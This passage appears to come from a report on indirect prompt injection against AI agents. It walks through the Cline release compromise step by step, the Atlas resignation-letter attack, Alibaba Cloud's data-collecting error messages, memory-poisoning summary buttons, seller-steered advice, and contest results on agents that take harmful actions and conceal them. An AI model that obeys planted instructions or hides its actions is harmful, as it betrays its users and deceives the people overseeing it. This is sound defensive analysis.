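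Detectors that look for typical attack wording work much worse on CVs. In one test on 10,000 CVs, two general-purpose detectors found only 5% and 7% of the CVs with hidden text. A third detector found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

None of these checks helps when the planted text is visible. A supplier can print a false correction in ordinary type, and a picture of the page will include it. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the record with other sources, such as the manufacturer's own data or an earlier version of the sheet. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to check that every warning in the original document appears in the summary. That takes nearly as long as writing the summary by hand, so a company would have to reserve it for documents where a missing line could injure someone.

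## A GitHub issue that led to an unauthorised release of the Cline coding tool

The Copilot and Gemini leaks were researchers' demonstrations, with no known victims. But in February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI tool that writes and edits code for programmers. This version also installed a second program on users' computers. The attacker probably got the means to publish it by opening a bug report whose title contained instructions for one of Cline's own agents.

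Adnan Khan (2026) made the weakness public in *Clinejection* eight days before the unauthorised release. Saoud Rizwan (2026) published Cline's own account, *Post-mortem*, a week after the release. The two agree on how the attack could work and on how Cline handled it.

### The issue tracker, the sorting agent and the nightly release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. A project there can have a public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an AI agent to save staff time by handling new issues first. Each new issue started a session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which read the issue, looked through the code and responded.

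The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a system that runs jobs on temporary computers at set times or when something happens in a project. Another job in the same project built and published a test version of Cline every night. Publishing it to three public catalogues required tokens, which are long passwords used by software. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX distribute the version of Cline for code editors, and npm distributes the version for text terminals.

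The sorting agent had no access to those tokens. It could read the code but not change it, and it could write on issues. But Cline also let it run any command on its temporary computer and let any GitHub user start it.

### From the issue title to the release tokens

| Step | What the attacker gained | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue | Text in the agent's prompt | The prompt included the title of every new issue |
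| Claude installs a package that the title asks for | A program running on the agent's temporary computer | Claude obeyed the title and could run commands |
| The program replaces stored files | A way into the nightly job | Both jobs used the same store |
| The nightly job loads the replaced files | A program running next to the release tokens | The job trusted whatever was in the store |
| The program copies the tokens | The power to publish full releases | Tokens for test versions also worked for full ones |
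| The attacker publishes a release | A program on users' computers | Cline had failed to cancel the npm token |

The title presented the package as necessary for the agent to continue. Installing a package can run a script that its author supplied, so Claude couldn't examine the attacker's program before it ran. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the package every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

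The store in the third row is a cache, where build jobs keep downloaded components so that later jobs can start faster. Any job on a project's main branch can add to it, even one unrelated to releases. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but it can fill the cache until the old entries are deleted and then add altered replacements. GitHub had changed its rules for clearing caches in November 2025, which cut the time this takes from up to a day to a few minutes.

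Only the step in the second row depends on a language model. Claude ran a program after reading a stranger's instruction, and ordinary software did the rest. Khan and Rizwan both write that the separate techniques were old and that the problem was their combination. Previously, an outsider who wanted to run a program in a project's build system usually had to get code into the project or take over a developer's account, but here they only had to open an issue.

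A more resistant model would have slowed the attack but not prevented it. The attacker could open as many issues as he liked, so a model that refused 19 titles out of 20 would still have installed the package eventually. Without the ability to run commands, though, Claude could not have started the attacker's program even if it had followed his instructions. Rizwan accepts this, and calls Cline's set-up "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which means letting them all run commands on the machine.

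Other projects have built agents this way too. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found a related fault in GitHub's official collection of templates. One example puts the text of an issue into a model's prompt and then pastes the model's answer into a command, so developers who copy it introduce the fault into their own projects. *GitInject* (2026) ran eleven attacks on automated build jobs that used models from four providers. The main failure it reports is that agents treated configuration files in a stranger's proposed change as instructions from the project's owner, before anyone had accepted the change.

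OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026) report in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they started from an agent that labelled issues and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as the official Codex package on npm. The labelling agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, which they also had to escape. Their company sells software for finding such attack routes, but OpenAI allowed them to publish the account.

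### How firmly the evidence ties the issue to the release

Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title and says that a third party used the exposed token. He does not say that Cline found a trace of the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

The circumstantial evidence is strong. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) describes using an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and recovering a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title contained a planted instruction much like the ones Khan had tried in his public copy of the project. Several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed from 31 January to 3 February, and Khan recognised signs of a cache attack, possibly made with a tool he had published himself. On 10 February someone wrote to him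 anonymously, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. The unauthorised release followed a week later.

Bargury concludes that someone had been watching Khan's GitHub activity and copied his work. The similarity of the texts makes this likely, although another security company had already described the same kind of fault in public. He also believes the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, because the same account had tried a different technique on a test project where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. That motive is a guess, and no public evidence proves that whoever opened the issue also published the release. The Hacker News reported that the culprit and the purpose were unknown.

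### What went out on 17 February

Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline compared it with the previous version, 2.2.3, and found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw, a free and popular agent that people run on their own computers. The tool worked exactly as before for programmers who updated that morning, but they also got an agent they had not asked for.

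The official advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), says that Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. The unauthorised version was therefore the newest one for 7 hours and 57 minutes. According to Rizwan, both steps were done by 11:23. Deprecation only attaches a warning, and Henrik Plate (2026) noted in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the 2.3.0 file was still available when he wrote.

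The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Sai Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). It is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. A blog post that LWN, a news site for programmers, shared under the title *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) treated each download as a separate developer's computer. But build systems and security scanners also download packages, and one person may install the same version several times. Microsoft's security staff saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. Nobody has published a count of affected computers.

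The advisory rates the severity as low, and Plate thought the release was more like a prank than a serious attack. Likhith, whose company sells protection against such releases, warns that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with access to files and passwords. Plate's description is more accurate here, because the added line installed OpenClaw but did not start its background service.

The low rating fits what the attacker chose to install, but Bargury's objection to it also has merit, because the same token would have let the attacker install a program that stole passwords. An attacker with the token for the editor version could have done even more damage, since Cline had recently celebrated five million installs and many editors update their extensions automatically. Cline had replaced the tokens for both editor catalogues on 9 February, and found no unauthorised version in either.

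### Who noticed, and what delayed the response

The early steps looked normal. Reading issues was the agent's job, and build systems routinely install packages. About five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed its title to "user error", so in the tracker it would have looked like a mistake that had already been resolved. The nightly job then ran at its usual time.

The attack was not completely silent, because the failed nightly jobs were visible errors. But a build can fail for many harmless reasons, and these failures produced no message pointing to stolen tokens. Khan understood them because he was looking for signs of an attack he already knew was possible.

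He had found the weakness in late December and reported it on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a developer on 8 January, to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and to the security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The planted issue had arrived on 28 January, almost four weeks after his first report, so removing the agent in early January would have closed this route before anyone is known to have used it.

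Cline then made a second mistake on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its tokens. Staff checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not include the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous warning, Cline replied that it had revoked everything and that all 41 npm versions from the period matched its source code. The check of past releases was sound, but it could not show whether the stolen token still worked, and the token stayed valid for another six days. Cline says it now tests that old credentials have stopped working.

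Fourteen minutes after version 2.3.0 was released, Likhith's company flagged it. The clue was in npm's public record. Normal releases came from GitHub Actions with provenance, a signed statement of which source code and which job had produced them. Plate reproduces the entries for a nightly version, which has this statement, and for 2.3.0, which came from an ordinary user account and has none. The difference was publicly visible from the first minute, but npm accepted the release. The clean version followed 7 hours and 43 minutes after the flag. Rizwan does not say when Cline's staff first heard about the release, which happened in the middle of the night Pacific time.

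### A resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply

An unintended action can also be much smaller than a software release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, a web browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a second model to attack this agent. The attacking model proposed a planted text, received a simulation of how the agent would reason and act on it, and revised the text several times.

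One of the attacks it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to the company, as reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the new version noticed the planted email and warned the user. Catching that email in one repeat test is weak evidence that the agent would catch others, and OpenAI's post gives no success rate from before or after the training. Like David C, the company doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

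The letter would reach only one person, whereas the Cline release went to everyone who installed or updated the terminal version that morning, but the letter may be harder to take back. Cline could stop the spread by publishing a new version, and users could remove OpenClaw with a single command, though they had to do this themselves because updating Cline left OpenClaw in place. Deleting the letter from the Sent folder would not help once the chief executive had read it. The employee would have to convince her employer that she never meant to resign, even though the mail system had correctly recorded the message as coming from her account. Whether the employer could hold her to the resignation would depend on her contract and local law.

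The timing would make it worse, because someone who asks for an out-of-office reply is usually about to stop reading her mail. She might notice that the reply was missing, but if she didn't, her employer could have a week to act on the letter before she saw an answer.

Whether an action can be undone therefore depends a good deal on what has happened since. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a token, but it cannot make people forget what they have read or recover passwords that someone has copied. If version 2.3.0 had stolen passwords, every user would still have had to replace them after removing it. The Cline release was so easy to clean up mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program.

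### Where a person's approval would have helped

Asking the user before each important action is the obvious remedy, and it suits the case of the resignation letter. The user is present, rarely writes to the chief executive, and can understand the letter without special knowledge. OpenAI says that its agents are designed to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase, and it tells users to read these requests carefully. It does not say whether the agent asked in this test. As with Gemini's calendar event, such a request protects the user only if it shows the whole text, because someone expecting an out-of-office reply might well approve an email without knowing what it said.

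Cline's sorting agent ran without a user. It answered strangers at any hour so that staff would not have to, and the planted issue arrived at 7:51 p.m. Pacific time. Cline would have gained little from the agent if a developer had to approve every command.

The developer might also have approved the request, because it would have been to install a helper package, which programmers do every day. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration of this problem by Mozilla's security research group 0DIN. A coding agent followed ordinary setup instructions, met an error and ran the suggested fix, which fetched a harmful program from the attacker's server. The program was not in the project's files, so neither the agent nor a person could have found it by reviewing them. 0DIN wants agents to show what a command will actually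 execute. People could then make better-informed approval decisions, but software cannot always determine what will run, because the attacker's server can send something different each time.

Cline required a person's approval for its full releases, and told Khan that this had reduced the exposure. But the nightly job ran without approval, and its npm token could publish a full release from any computer, so the attacker did not need to go through the approval step.

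Approval works only if the action can't be taken without it. Cline had already set up npm to accept releases from its GitHub jobs, but as far as Plate could tell from the record, it had left the older tokens working. It now publishes only through GitHub Actions and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. An attacker who got a program into a release job could still try to publish from inside it, so Cline also stopped those jobs from using the cache.

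A developer can reasonably approve each full release, because there are far fewer releases than commands. Whether they catch a bad release depends on what they look at. The program in version 2.3.0 was the same as before, so trying it out would have revealed nothing, but a comparison with the previous version would have shown one new line that installed an unrelated agent. Plate's company detected the release partly through such a comparison.

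Nightly versions come out too often for anyone to check each one carefully. Khan advises publishing them as a separate package, with tokens that cannot publish to the main one, so that a bad nightly version reaches only the people who chose to test it. Likhith recommends that users refuse any version less than two days old, a check his company sells, because he says most such attacks are discovered within a day. Anyone who followed that rule would have gone straight from 2.2.3 to 2.4.0.

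## A cloud provider's error messages that asked agents for local data

The planted text in the Cline case came from a stranger. In December 2026, a developer reported that his AI agent had received similar text from his own supplier, Alibaba Cloud, which rents out servers, databases and storage. Customers can manage these services with the company's command-line tool, which takes typed commands and prints results as text. Alibaba Cloud also promotes the tool for AI agents, because they can write the commands and read the results directly.

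### What came back, and what the developer checked

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had been using the tool normally for about an hour when calls began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the failures affected servers, databases, billing and identity services, while one route to stored files kept working. Some calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for the agent. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and told the agent to send these details to a given address:

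- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the user's code changes
- its public internet address, and the provider, region and machine if it ran in a cloud
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools

The developer's queries did not require any of this data, and he sent nothing. The reported list contains no passwords, and a cloud provider normally knows which account and internet address a call comes from. The last item is the most sensitive because an agent's task and instructions may describe an unreleased product or a client's systems.

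The text could have come from a tampered copy of the tool or a program intercepting his traffic. To test this, he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital proof of which domain a server belongs to. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. An interceptor would usually need the computer to trust an extra certificate, and he found none on his Mac.

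He also tried curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Such programs send a short string that gives their name and version. He got the strange text through curl only when he copied the official tool's string exactly. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese news report, adds that changing the version number or computer type in the string made the text disappear. It says normal responses then returned, whereas The Hacker News says he got ordinary errors. If normal responses returned, anyone could have escaped the block by changing a few characters.

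These checks were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The company's reply settled where the text came from.

### The company's explanation

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud said through its customer-service account on the social network Weibo that the text was a security measure. It said frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a rule that blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the agent was running in. The company said it wanted to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use and get better at recognising abuse, and that it would use the details only for security.

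It also promised to change the rule so that it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. It said that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts", in The Hacker News's translation. The promise about prompts does not rule out collecting the same details some other way.

The company blamed frequent calls, but the developer received the text after a single request that carried the tool's string. His account or connection may already have been flagged because of his earlier hour of heavy use, though nobody has confirmed this.

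No public evidence shows that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any, so this was an attempted injection and not a proven silent failure. The attempt was also partly visible, because the developer could see his calls failing. But people use agents partly to avoid dealing with errors themselves. An agent that read the message as a login requirement might have sent the details and tried again. If the service then answered, the agent might have reported only the final result.

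### Why checking the source would not have helped

Labelling the text by its source would not have exposed this request, because an accurate label would have read "reply from Alibaba Cloud". The connection was secure, the domain was correct and the developer had chosen the company as a supplier.

The cloud provider had the authority to answer the query, refuse it or ask the customer to slow down, but not to make the customer's agent collect information from his computer. As in the case of the friend who redirected a refund, knowing who sent the text was not enough to show what the sender was entitled to decide.

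Agents also expect instructions in error messages. When a call fails because a date has the wrong format, the error usually explains what to change, and an agent that ignored it would get stuck. A request for "attestation" from a genuine service looks much like a routine correction, and the experiments on instructions from other people found that agents follow plausible requests more often than obvious injections.

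Comparing the message with the task would have worked better, because listing servers does not require the email address on somebody's code changes, whoever asks for it. Software could also have blocked the agent from sending data to any web address the task did not need. A simpler list of permitted sites would have helped only if the web address in the message was outside Alibaba Cloud's own domains, because the agent had to contact those domains to do its work.

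### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already planting instructions for their customers' assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, much like the links in Reprompt. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

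Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" in Microsoft's own summary) from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health, legal services and food. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) wrongly reports over 50 companies. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts included instructions for the assistant to memorise whole passages of advertising.

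Many assistants have a memory of saved facts and preferences that they can use in later conversations, so a user can say just once that she wants short answers. Suppose she clicks a summary button on an accounting firm's blog, and the assistant saves a note that the firm is an authority on tax. A month later she asks which accountant to hire. The software supplies the note along with her question, and the model can't tell that she didn't write the note. The model may put the firm first or describe its weaknesses more gently.

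She would have trouble spotting the influence, because the recommendation may be reasonable and factually accurate. The planted text arrived in a different conversation, so she wouldn't find it by rereading the current one. She could find the note in the assistant's settings if she thought to look, but she might mistake it for something she had once said.

People outside the company may also gain this influence. Microsoft points out that many of these websites carry comments and forum posts by strangers. If an assistant has learned to trust the whole site, it may give those posts extra weight.

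Microsoft counted attempts, however, and does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later answers changed. Its example of the harm, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud company after a biased recommendation, is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's Copilot. The count also omits buttons whose links did not appear in the email Microsoft examined, so it does not measure how common the practice is.

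### Sellers who steer an assistant's advice

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether biased advice changes what people choose when it comes from proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request. In their experiment, a seller could write text attached to its own product but could not see the user's data, change the product's listed facts or give the agent new permissions.

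The injected text steered the agent's advice with instructions to concentrate on the seller's product, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The seller didn't need to know anything about the user, because the agent supplied the personal details.

The researchers wrote 144 test cases covering shopping, travel, software and office decisions. Each case offered three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, and it was stronger than its rivals in a third of the cases, comparable in a third and weaker in a third. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the advice, and six other language-model set-ups, one of which also used GPT-5, played the user. The researchers ran every case once with neutral text and once with the injection, in three simulated environments. The table shows the average share of cases in which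 the simulated user chose the seller's product.

| Environment | What the agent could draw on | Neutral text | Injected text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | The user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | Context chosen by software that also decides when to offer help | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | Stored memories about the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The personal connection mattered most. With GPT-5 as both agent and user in PARE, telling the agent to focus on the product raised the share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the personal connection raised it to 79.9%, and adding the offer of help as well raised it to 88.2%. Offers of help without the personal connection brought no improvement; the share was 34.0%.

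Wang and colleagues then showed simulated users saved recommendations from 43 of the PARE cases again. Making the impersonal version about twice as long raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while the shorter personal version reached 90.7%. Users rejected every version that matched the product to the wrong requirements.

The large gain in PARE needs careful interpretation because the injection made the agent promote one product and also give more persuasive advice. With neutral text, the agent almost never used the notes to explain why the seller's product suited the user, and GPT-5, acting as the user, chose no product in about 64% of cases. A fairer comparison would be with an agent told to personalise its advice for whichever product suited the user best. In ProPerSim, where the agent already used stored memories, the gain was less than half as large.

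In a smaller test of 25 tasks, a provider wanted the user to accept a commitment such as an unpaid responsibility or a recurring task. GPT-5 played both the agent and the user, who could exchange up to five rounds of messages. The agent supported the provider's goal in 92% of conversations with the injection and 32% without it. But the user fully approved in only six tasks (24%) with the injection, compared with two (8%) without it.

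No real people took part in either test, and a person spending their own money may be harder to persuade than a simulated user. GPT-5 also dates from 2025. The researchers did not test defences or try to make the injections more effective, so the study shows what can happen once an agent accepts a seller's text but does not measure how often sellers could achieve that.

These results weaken the case for relying on the user's approval, because the simulated users made the final choice themselves but relied on advice that an outsider had shaped. The attack also didn't need to leak any data, since the agent used the private information on the seller's behalf without sending it anywhere.

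### Attack, defence or marketing

All three practices count as prompt injection under the definition used here, which depends on authority, not motive. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that permission to publish product content "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent". Calling the practices attacks is more contentious, since the senders had ordinary business reasons and may have intended no harm.

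Alibaba Cloud has the strongest case that it was defending itself. A burst of automated calls may come from a customer's busy agent or from a thief using a stolen key, and the traffic can look the same. The agent's task and instructions might help distinguish the two, but the provider cannot see them. Alibaba Cloud had already blocked the calls, and the customer could refuse to answer.

But the company asked the agent instead of the customer, who had the right to refuse. It could have addressed the error message to the customer or contacted him through his account. The method was also poorly suited to catching thieves, because a thief can tell an agent to ignore the request or lie. Most of the data would have come from honest customers whose agents complied. ICML also planted text to enforce its rules, but it had authority over its reviewers and collected nothing from their computers.

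Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a more open method: a setting that makes the command-line tool identify its user as an AI agent with each request, so the company can tell agents from people. An abuser could leave the setting off, but a customer who turns it on has agreed to be identified.

Alibaba had objected to another company's hidden checks months earlier. 钟 (2026), in *Claude Code内置监控后门引发信任崩塌*, reports that Alibaba barred its staff from using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 July. Developers had found code in it that read a computer's time zone and network settings to identify users in China, then hid the result in ordinary requests. An Anthropic engineer said the code was meant to detect prohibited access and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers, and that the company had begun removing it. This was ordinary program code, not prompt injection, but in both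 disputes the supplier cited abuse and customers objected that it had collected information without asking.

The companies behind the summary buttons can say that they took no data. Businesses have long competed for higher search rankings through search engine optimisation (SEO), and suppliers of the button software market it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Visitors choose to press the button, and they can inspect the link first and delete the memory later. CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls the technique "currently legal", but this is a journalist's description, not a court's finding.

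Microsoft compares it instead to adware, software that installs itself without clear consent and keeps showing advertisements. The comparison is fair with regard to consent, because someone who presses a button marked "Summarize" has asked only for a summary. Being able to delete a saved preference is little use to someone who doesn't know it exists. Stating on the button that it also saves a preference would meet most of this objection, but probably far fewer people would press it.

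Sellers have a stronger argument for writing to agents in product listings, because they are entitled to praise what they sell and an agent has to read the listing to compare products. A claim about battery life gives the agent a fact to weigh for the user. But a seller has no more authority to tell the agent how to treat the user, for example by connecting the product with her private history, than to give orders to her human assistant.

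## How often a successful attack leaves no sign for the user

Most experiments on prompt injection count an attack as successful once the agent has carried out the attacker's action. This criterion doesn't cover whether the output people usually look at appears normal, which is the last of the three tests for a silent failure. Suppose a user asks her assistant about her spending, and an injected instruction makes it change her password too. She can call her bank if the answer mentions the password change, but has no reason to call if it mentions only her spending.

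### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public contest in which attackers usually had to hide the agent's action as well as cause it. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the contest for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it.

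Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an agent's work on an ordinary request. The participant wrote the text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or a web page advertisement. In one scenario, the user asked which of her emails were urgent, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

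A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the planted text and the harmful action. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion used. The organisers used both checks in 32 scenarios, only the language model in two and only the program in seven. In those seven, an attack could count as a success even if the agent openly reported what it had done.

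464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2% of all attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of agent | How it works | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Calls services such as shops, banks and home devices | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
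| Coding | Runs commands and edits programs | 15 | 2.51% |

The ranking of task types by attack success rate differed between models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% of attempts on computer-use tasks succeeded, nearly double the rate for tool use. The rate for coding may also be lower because the organisers based the coding scenarios on records of real sessions, which may resemble the material developers use for safety training. If so, the lower rate does not mean that coding agents are safer in real use.

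Participants had far more information than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The EchoLeak researchers, by contrast, had to guess what an employee might ask Copilot. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. They did not test attacks over several turns.

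The organisers also switched off reasoning (the working-out that many models do before they answer) for all but three models, and asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. A finished product might therefore resist more of these attacks. The organisers directly compared results with reasoning on and off only once, and the difference was modest. When they later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

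The rates also depend on who took part and how they worked. Participants could try many drafts and submit only the best, but every draft counted as an attempt. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models did best. However, participants saw only made-up names for the models, so they could not tell which company's model they were attacking.

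### The action and its concealment

Some attacks got the agent to take the harmful action but counted as failures because the reply revealed the attack or missed another criterion. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. When it did, the reply passed the check about 53% of the time, so the overall attack success rate was 8.5%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions came with a reply that didn't reveal them. These hidden actions occurred in 0.5% of all attempts, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% rate is the relevant one for a company worried about any unauthorised payment, and the 0.5% rate is relevant for a company worried only about payments that the assistant never mentions.

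Models that took fewer harmful actions did not always reveal a larger share of them in their replies. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but 37.8% of its harmful actions came with a reply that passed the check for signs of an attack, compared with 33.2% for Nova 1 Premier. Developers cannot assume that training a model to refuse planted instructions will also make it report the ones it follows.

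### What a 0.5% rate means over 200 attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can lead to a successful attack. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight attempts give a better than even chance.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 200 employees who use the same assistant. At one extreme, the assistant has a separate 0.5% chance of following the email each time it reads it, and the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. At the other, one email text in 200 always works and the rest never do. The attacker then has only a 0.5% chance of any success, but a text that works will succeed against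 all 200 employees. The average number of victims is one in both cases.

Real models fall between the two. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. An attack that has succeeded once is therefore far more dangerous than a new one. The rate also varied by scenario. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and its chance of failure in some of the other 13 must have been well above 0.5%.

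Attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked before. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on less resistant models seldom worked on more resistant ones.

The 63% is best read as an illustration of how small chances add up, not as a forecast for a particular company. An outsider who knows less than the contestants would have a lower chance per attempt, while someone who can test texts privately on the same model might need only one email.

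### Newer models and longer tasks

None of the 13 contest models is a current leading model, and some of their successors are harder to attack. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because some participants had developed their attacks against the older one.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) tested 19 models on up to 40 tasks each. The models worked by typing commands to do things such as repair a program, organise files or set up a server. The researchers planted one of 56 harmful instructions where the model would come across it, for instance in a file, a file name or the output of a command. The attacker's goals included copying passwords, granting extra access and installing harmful software.

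The researchers measured attack success in two ways. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and conventional software checked for traces such as an altered file. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the average success rate across models was 19.6% by the first method and 15.4% by the second. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% by the first method. Each model openly refused the planted instruction in at most 1.0% of its runs.

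| Model | Attack succeeded, by language model | Attack succeeded, by software check | User's task completed without attack | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

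GPT-5 comes closest to failing silently. It followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of its runs and completed the user's task about as often as it did without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the requested work. A programmer who checked only whether the program ran would usually have found no problem.

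The researchers' spending limit for each task cut many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, possibly before the agent reached the planted text or acted on it, so the model's 3.2% does not show that it resisted attacks well. The software check found traces of an attack in 11.4% of its runs.

The language model that judged the runs, GPT-4o-mini, also missed attacks. In a hand-labelled sample, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. The researchers drew nearly half of this sample from runs on which several judging models disagreed, so the 40% miss rate would be too high for the whole experiment. The misses still suggest that the published rates are more likely too low than too high.

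A success rate also depends on the software around the model. All 19 models ran in a simple research agent that could do anything through typed commands. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked there and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102, or 22.4%, worked again. The replay left out attacks that had failed in the research agent, so it does not give an overall success rate for either product. But it does show that a figure for a model may not hold in a different agent built on it.

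These rates are not directly comparable with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5%. The contest's rates include every failed draft of an attack, and a successful attack usually had to be concealed. INFUSE used a fixed set of instructions and counted any influence on the agent's actions, so an agent that began to comply and then failed could still count as compromised.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than any model in INFUSE, almost never followed injected text in the AppWorld experiment. That text was fixed in advance, so we can't infer from this result how the models would fare against hundreds of people who revise their attacks. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. Developers have started to use its tests before a release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan prompt-injection test and a public attack challenge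 among the outside evaluations of the company's first open-weight model.

### Covert and overt success

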